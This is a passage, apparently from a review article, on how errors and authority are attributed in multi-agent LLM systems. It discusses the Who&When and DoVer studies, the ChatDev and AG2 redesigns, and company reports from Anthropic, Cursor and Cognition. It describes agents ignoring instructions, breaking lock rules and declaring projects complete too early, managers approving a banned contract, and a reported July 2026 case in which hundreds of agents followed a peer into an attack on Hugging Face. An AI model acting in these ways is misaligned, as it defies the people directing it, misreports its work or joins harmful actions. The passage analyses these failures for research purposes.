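Whether an error counts as decisive depends on what the later steps do once it is corrected. Suppose a search agent downloads the wrong year's report, and a second agent later adds up the figures incorrectly. If the second agent would make its mistake even with the right report, the run still fails when only one of the errors is corrected, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Under that assumption, correcting the download makes the run succeed, but so would correcting almost any early mistake.

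The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of these systems, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team to answer a single question. The remaining system, Magentic-One, supplied 58 runs. Three experts blamed one agent and one step for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per log. They judged what a correction would have achieved by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations.

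Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for GPT-4o to identify the agent and step: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table averages results over both kinds of system, and over prompts with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
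|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The step score is less than three points above chance, and all three methods scored close to zero on logs of 93 steps or more. Random guessing is also a weak baseline for identifying the agent. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent, WebSurfer, made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a method that always blamed it would also have beaten random guessing.

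Part of the poor result came from the prompt. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the whole-log method and found that GPT-4o often named steps that didn't exist. Numbering the steps in the log raised its accuracy at identifying the step at fault from 6.0% to 20.7% for Magentic-One and from 15.3% to 40.5% for the CaptainAgent teams. When the prompt also included the human annotators' guidelines, GPT-5 reached 45.8% on the CaptainAgent teams and GPT-4o 35.5%, but both models scored 23.6% on the longer Magentic-One logs. All these prompts included the correct answer to the task, which developers have during testing but not when users ask their own questions.

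### One run can have several culprits

Searching for a decisive step assumes each run has one. *AgentRx* makes a similar assumption when its annotators categorise a run's critical step. Under the Who&When guidelines, which Ma and colleagues reprint, annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake and then that agent's first mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one.

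Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and found the label uncertain in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine runs, the system had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own errors. In five, either the orchestrator or a subagent could be blamed. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain and only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. But the reviewers had already compared the models' answers with the labels, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that those answers didn't match.

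One of these runs used a question that started from a NASA picture of the day from August 2015, and the system made four attempts to answer it. In the first, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to scroll to the bottom of a page, but WebSurfer didn't, and the annotators blamed that step. Ma and colleagues later found that WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page, so it probably couldn't carry out the instruction, even though the step looks like disobedience.

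In the second attempt, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a year in a calendar that didn't let users choose the year. WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem, as it should have. Departing from the instruction wasn't excess independence, because the instruction was impossible to follow.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared the step where the error first entered each of 88 Who&When runs with the step labelled as the one whose correction would have saved the run. The two steps were the same in 40 runs. In 37, the error entered earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption. In the remaining 11, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents had repaired, and a different error ruined the run.

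Of the 95 failed runs in that study, 26 had a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, and eight more had a second fault in the surrounding software. A language model annotated the runs, and the study has no figures for its agreement with human annotators, so these counts are approximate. Even so, it is hard to believe that every failed run had only one fault.

The same study found ten CaptainAgent runs in which the manager had given its team a garbled task or a different one. In such runs, a subagent that never saw the original question can give the first wrong answer in the log, even though the manager is at fault.

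### Editing a run and replaying it

Replaying a run can test what annotators can only guess. DoVer, the method that gives Ma and colleagues' paper its title, works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected agent and step.
3. It writes an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction for a subagent.
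4. The system returns to its saved state at that step, inserts the edit and continues from there.

The researchers needed fresh runs for this because published logs don't contain enough of the system's state. They used GPT-4o for the agents and the edits, and ran each edit three times. They gave three sets of questions to Magentic-One and a fourth, on school mathematics, to a team built with AG2.

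| Questions | Edits | Reruns that succeeded | Edits with an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported |

These figures don't show how much the edits helped. GPT-4o's answers vary, so some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any edit. The mathematics team had failed on only 214 of 2,400 problems, and bad luck may explain many of those failures. Replaying the runs from the same steps without edits would settle this, but Ma and colleagues don't report doing so. They compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, and neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. But both methods act at the end of a run, so the comparison doesn't show what restarting from the middle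 without an edit would have achieved.

The model that wrote the edits also had access to the correct answer. In a new run of the NASA question, the edited instruction was for WebSurfer to search the picture archive for the right week and look for the words "city lights" or "horizon". The run succeeded, which shows that WebSurfer could do the task with better directions, but an orchestrator without the answer might not have suggested those words. The suspected error was WebSurfer's aimless scrolling, but the repair changed the orchestrator's instruction, so changing one agent's message can fix a run even when a different agent made the mistake.

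Ma and colleagues also report that different edits could each fix the same failed task. If either of two repairs works on its own, there is no good way to say which error was the real cause.

#### Did the subagents carry out the edits?

Agents often did not carry out the edits. Ma and colleagues don't publish a compliance rate, but we can estimate one from their categories. They called an edit validated if at least two of its three reruns succeeded. If fewer succeeded, they called the suspicion partly validated or refuted only when a language model judged that agents had carried out the edit in at least two reruns. They called the rest inconclusive, mostly because the agents hadn't carried out the edit often enough.

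Of the 234 edits to Magentic-One runs, 49 were validated, 16 partly validated, 46 refuted and 123 inconclusive. Agents therefore carried out the edit in at least two reruns in the 62 partly validated or refuted cases (26%), and may have done so in the 49 validated cases too. About two thirds of the 185 edits that didn't rescue the run were inconclusive.

A subagent can look too independent when it lacks the tools to carry out an improved instruction, as in the cases that Ma and colleagues examined. In one, the edited message told WebSurfer to jump to the end of an article and look for the paper it cited, but WebSurfer scrolled down only one page and never reached the references. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages could solve three of the inconclusive cases. Three is a small share of 123,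 so other causes, including subagents disregarding instructions, could still account for many of the rest.

The opposite also happened when WebSurfer followed an instruction it had grounds to question. In a question about a Florida train timetable, the model that diagnosed the run wrongly concluded that WebSurfer had failed to find a data file. The edit told WebSurfer to open the file, and WebSurfer opened it again, although it had already done so. This only wasted time, because the run had also failed without the edit.

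### Letting superiors end the talks in ChatDev

Developers can change who decides in every run instead of repairing single runs. Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the user's conditions. They count this as disobeying a role. But ChatDev's designers let either participant end a conversation, so the product officer may not have broken any rule.

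The first redesign changed the agents' prompts so that only superiors could end a conversation. The chief executive's new prompt gives it the authority to make final decisions and end conversations, and the other roles' prompts state whom they report to. The redesign also added instructions for the test engineer to check edge cases, not just superficial ones, and a more detailed job description for the code reviewer. The paper includes new prompts for five roles, but not for the product officer, whose behaviour led to the change.

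The second redesign turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a cycle. The process ends only when the chief technology officer confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Cemri and colleagues don't make clear whether this version also used the new prompts.

They tested both versions with GPT-4o on 32 programming tasks, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, and the p-values in the table are calculated from those counts.

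| Version of ChatDev | Tasks solved | Success rate | p, Fisher's exact test | p, if no solved task was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% | | |
| New prompts | 11 of 32 | 34.4% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Review cycle | 13 of 32 | 40.6% | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly. The original version and the one with new prompts solved 19 tasks between them. If the prompts made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 11 would occur in 58% of cases. For the review cycle, the figure is 29%.

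This test treats the versions as if they had worked on separate tasks, but they worked on the same ones. A paired test, which counts only the tasks that one version solved and the other didn't, could be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report which tasks each version solved. In the most favourable case, each redesign solved every task the original solved, plus a few more. Five gains and no losses give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. If the review cycle instead gained six tasks and lost one, p would be 0.13. Neither redesign reaches the usual threshold of 0.05 under any pattern of gains and losses.

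The results don't show that the redesigns failed, either, because a rough 95% confidence interval for the review cycle's effect runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 38. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the original version already solved 89.6%. The new prompts raised this to 90.3% and the review cycle to 91.5%, gains of about one and three problems.

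The paper's explanations of these gains vary. The introduction says that giving the chief executive the final say contributed to the 9.4-point gain, but a later section attributes it only to better role descriptions. The main text attributes the 15.6-point gain to a new step that verifies high-level objectives, while the appendix attributes it to the review cycle that the technology officer must close. Both accounts almost certainly describe the same experiment, because a gain of 15.6 points is five tasks out of 32, and the 30-task benchmark named in the main text can't produce it. The technology officer's confirmation could count as the verification step, but the main text leaves out the repeated reviews, which give the programmer more chances to fix the program.

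### Adding a verifier with the final say in AG2

The AG2 experiments are larger, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. Cemri and colleagues tested both the improved prompt with its "None" option and a version that replaced the original two agents with three: a Problem Solver that reasons without tools, a Coder that writes Python, and a Verifier that compares their solutions. Only the Verifier can end the conversation.

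| Version of AG2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Improved prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the improved prompt produced a significant gain but the new roles did not (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes did (p = 0.03 for each). That is the lowest p-value a paired Wilcoxon test can produce with six repetitions, so if Cemri and colleagues used the paired version, every repetition improved. But all the repetitions used the same 200 problems, so the test shows that the gain was consistent on those problems, and it might not carry over to others.

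The three-role version gave the Verifier the final say, but its prompts also told the Problem Solver and the Coder to develop solutions independently of the other agents. The Verifier had to wait for both solutions, and its prompt also included the "None" option. If accuracy rises after these changes, the cause could be the final say, the second solution, the "None" option or a combination.

The prompts may not have made the agents independent. In the paper's sample conversation, the Problem Solver calculates that a girl must mow a lawn 17 times to afford a jacket and shoes. The Coder reads this, writes a program and, before anyone runs it, predicts that it will output 17 and confirm the Problem Solver's answer. The answer is right, but the Coder had already seen the solution it was supposed to check. To get two independent solutions, a developer would have to hide each agent's work from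 the other until both had finished.

The AG2 results also show that a new arrangement of agents can reduce the failures annotators notice without solving more problems, so a drop in failure labels is weak evidence of a better system. Cemri and colleagues labelled runs from before and after the redesigns, and concluded from the labels that changing the arrangement of agents worked better than changing the prompts in both AG2 and ChatDev. But in AG2 the improved prompt was more accurate than the new arrangement with both models, clearly so with GPT-4.

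### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same tasks

ChatDev and MetaGPT differ far more than two versions of one system would. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, which Cemri and colleagues attribute to the standard operating procedures in the prompts of MetaGPT's agents. ChatDev did better on verification, which they attribute to its testing and review phases.

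Their counts for the open models, added up by category, allow a check on this explanation.

| Labels in 100 runs | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Coordination between agents | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| Verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |

With Qwen, MetaGPT had 78% fewer design failures than ChatDev, but almost as many coordination failures and 4.5 times as many verification failures. With CodeLlama, it had 16% fewer design failures, 50% fewer coordination failures and slightly fewer verification failures. ChatDev's separate review phases can't be much of an advantage when a model as weak as CodeLlama does the reviewing.

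The effect of the organisation therefore depends on the model, so it is hard to say which matters more. When Cemri and colleagues switched the model in MetaGPT from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-4o, design failures fell by 39%, less than the difference between ChatDev and MetaGPT. Switching from CodeLlama to Qwen cut them by 83%, more than that difference.

MetaGPT's fewer failure labels also didn't mean many more working programs. In the smaller sample with GPT-4o, it apparently succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and ChatDev in ten. Label counts and success can differ because repeated steps, for example, count as failures even when the program works.

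### What bundled changes can show about authority

The redesigns and the comparison of MetaGPT with ChatDev changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of authority. The AG2 results are good evidence that prompts and roles affect accuracy when the model stays the same. They also weaken the idea that giving one agent the final say is enough, because the new roles brought no significant gain with GPT-4. Hierarchy had no detectable effect on the failure rate in Pitre's debates either.

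There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that rank alone helps. All of ChatDev's agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive was a better judge than the product officer only to the extent that its prompt directed its attention to the user's conditions. A discussion will also tend to last longer if only one participant can end it, so a gain could come from the extra rounds. A rule that required both participants to agree before stopping might do just as well. These experiments also didn't measure the risk that the superior approves a faulty program and nobody else can keep the discussion open.

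A cleaner test would keep ChatDev's original prompts and change only whose signal ends a conversation: either agent's, only the superior's, only the subordinate's, or both together. A further set of runs would fix the number of rounds, to separate the effect of authority from that of extra discussion. The test would need far more than 32 tasks. If each version worked on separate tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25.0% to 34.4% would require about 370 tasks per version, and a rise to 40.6% would require about 140.

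## Reports from systems in use

Several companies that run multi-agent systems have described what went wrong on real work and how they responded. Such companies often change who decides, but they usually change other things at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) covers a product in which a lead agent plans a search and subagents carry it out in parallel. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a small office shop that an AI agent called Claudius ran under an AI manager. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote three accounts in 2026 of large groups of agents that program together. Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in 2025 and partly changed his mind in 2026.

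These accounts can't show how common a failure is because they don't include the number of instructions the agents received, the denominator needed to calculate d or f. Companies also choose which failures to publish, and probably prefer the ones they have fixed.

The companies behind these accounts also have products to sell. Anthropic sells access to its models, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Lin's research led to a feature for paying users, which Cursor announced in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026). SpaceX has since bought Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, and one of the models Lin tested is SpaceX's own Grok 4.5. The accounts are more useful as evidence of how failures arise.

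### Vague instructions that subagents filled in

Anthropic at first let its lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. All three followed the instruction, which allowed either reading, but the subagents had no way to coordinate with one another.

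Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that every subagent gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The prompt also includes guidance on how much effort to spend on a question, because early versions of the agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. Anthropic didn't compare the system with its earlier version, so this result doesn't measure the effect of better instructions. Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. The multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which typically uses about four times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

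Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, reports a much smaller difference on BrowseComp, where the model scored 86.57% with several agents and 83.73% with one. The tests differ, so the advantage hasn't necessarily shrunk. Neither result shows how well subagents followed instructions.

Cursor had similar trouble when its agents built a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents told to implement the browser specifications went into depth on features that few websites use. Asking for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced far more ambitious plans.

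One of Lin's examples is harder to classify. Cursor told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they appeared to disregard this and used some existing software libraries. Lin blames the instruction, and says a later run that listed the forbidden libraries corrected the problem. A list probably wouldn't have stopped agents that were deliberately overruling Cursor, so they may find a specific ban easier to apply than a general aim.

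### Clear rules that agents broke

The best example of agents disregarding a clear rule comes from Cursor's first arrangement, in which all agents had equal status. They chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. To prevent two agents from changing the file at once, each had to take a lock before using it and release the lock afterwards. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without taking one, and that twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three.

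More prompting didn't help. Lin concluded that the agents didn't understand why the lock mattered, which would make this a failure of ability rather than of independence. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and had the software reject an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. Lin attributes their caution to the lack of a hierarchy and says no agent took responsibility for the whole project.

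In a later version of Cursor's system, a single executor had to plan, assign tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the work was finished. It sometimes paused for no reason, stopped its subagents, did their work itself or declared the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many duties, so Cursor assigned planning and coding to separate agents, called planners and workers.

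Sometimes Cursor's own rules pushed workers away from their tasks. When Cursor required the code to be free of errors before every commit (a saved change), one typo could hold up the whole system. Workers couldn't finish their own tasks until somebody else's error was fixed, so many left them to fix it at the same time and got in one another's way. Cursor solved this by allowing a small number of errors, to be cleaned up later.

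In July 2026, Cursor compared an improved version of its system with the old one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual without seeing the original code. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* gives the most detail on the runs with Grok 4.5. A merge conflict occurs when agents make clashing changes to the same file.

| | Old version | New version |
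|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Score on a hidden test | Run paused before two hours | 80% after four hours |

The figure of 970 follows from Lin's statement that the old version committed about 70 times as fast. The old version had about one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its pace for four hours, it could have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Agents may therefore have clashed less mainly because they made far fewer changes. The new version still scored higher than the old one with all four combinations of models, and it eventually passed the whole test.

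When workers ran into a conflict, they tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. The same situation therefore led to what could be too much independence in some cases and too much deference in others. Lin attributes this to workers being bad at stopping to take in the other agent's context, which they would need to do to resolve the conflict properly. Cursor now has a neutral agent decide how to resolve these conflicts.

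Some planners also unknowingly designed the same component twice, and others kept undoing each other's changes. Planners now record what they decide in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles conflicting decisions.

Workers were also too reluctant to change core code that needed to change. Cursor let them make such changes outside their assignments if they left a comment explaining them. This resembles the permission to challenge that Huang and colleagues tested, and it suggests that some workers had deferred too much to existing code. But Cursor introduced all these remedies together and apparently ran each version once per combination of models, so the results can't show which remedies helped.

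### Bad instructions and managers that agree

Lin writes that agents "will follow instructions to the end, good or bad." For example, the first browser's architecture couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to the original specification. The agents followed a bad instruction, but Lin doesn't suggest they could have foreseen the problem.

Newer models may not be better in this respect. Cursor tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, in the SQLite experiment and found it more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording than the other models. Its runs spiralled out of control, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. Cursor hadn't had time to adapt its prompts to the new model, so better wording might have prevented the problem.

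In Project Vend, a manager agent gave way to the agent it managed. In the first phase, the agent Claudius lost money, partly because it gave customers too many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of the sale. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some of those requests may have deserved approval, so the ratio doesn't measure how often the manager was wrong. Still, Anthropic doubts that the manager helped and thinks the shop may have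 started making money in spite of it.

In the clearest case of agents agreeing when one should have objected, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A US law from 1958 bans such contracts, but neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash objected. Seymour Cash was already proposing terms for 400 pounds of onions when another employee mentioned the law, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan at once. The agents had apparently not known or not thought of the law, but they could have looked up whether the contract was legal before agreeing to it.

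On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence". Each answered the other's enthusiasm with more of its own. Anthropic eventually stopped these exchanges with more forceful prompts.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. That fits Pitre's debate results, where access to evidence helped more than hierarchy. Anthropic also says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because they ran on the same model. However, the shop got newer models and better tools during the same phase, and employees grew tired of pressing it for deals, so the improvement in profits has several possible causes.

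Agents can also follow a peer that nobody put in charge. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments in the projects that led up to the attack.

### Is apparent disobedience mostly missing context?

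Yan (2025) argues in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents seem to ignore instructions because they lack context. For example, an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, might ask one subagent for a background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first might build something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second might build a bird that moves wrongly. Each subagent has only a fragment of the task, but someone reading the trace might think they had ignored it.

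Yan argues that passing on the user's original request doesn't solve the problem. In real work, the meaning of a subtask can depend on anything in a long conversation, or on what the orchestrator found when it used its tools, so subagents would need the full trace. Even then, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's work. Because every action involves unstated decisions, one may draw in a realistic style and another in a cartoon style. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that does the work in sequence, with a second model to condense its history if it gets too long.

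The game is an invented example, but Yan also gives a real one. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made wrong edits because of slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, developers more often let one model do both steps.

Anthropic, whose account appeared a day after Yan's, agrees with part of this. It says that multi-agent systems don't suit tasks in which all agents need the same context, and that most programming has less work that can be done in parallel than research does. For research, though, it sees separate contexts as an advantage, because each subagent can read a great deal and return only what matters. A redundant search is also less harmful than two clashing changes to a program. To limit what gets lost between agents, Anthropic suggests that subagents save their results as files and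 send the lead agent a reference. It compares passing tasks between agents to a game of telephone, as Yan did in a session summarised in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

Cursor's approach is more radical because it is applied to programming. Its workers know nothing about the larger project and don't talk to each other. When they finish, they send the planner a note with their results, concerns and any departures from the task. Lin suspects that the system scales mainly because each agent has so little to keep track of.

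Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, objects that large demonstrations of this kind have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. The SQLite experiment three months later also had such a test. But Yan now accepts multi-agent systems in which only one agent writes and the others advise or review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% severe, and it works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan says this is because a model reasons better with less text to process, and because a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can question mistakes in them that the coding agent accepted. Withholding context can therefore reduce deference, at least in an agent whose job is to criticise.

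Yan's experience with orchestrators supports his original argument better. Devin can now act as a manager that assigns parts of a large task to other Devins. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions when they had little context on the code, and wrote them as if their subagents had the same context they did. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that others needed unless Cognition worked specifically on getting them to. Like the specialists in *OptAgent*, such a subagent may have too little information to judge the instructions it receives.

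Missing context convincingly explains the duplicated searches and many of the clashes between planners. It explains the broken locks less well, because Cursor's agents had the rule and kept breaking it despite repeated prompting. It also doesn't explain why a shop manager insisted on a 50% profit margin and then approved most requests for leniency.
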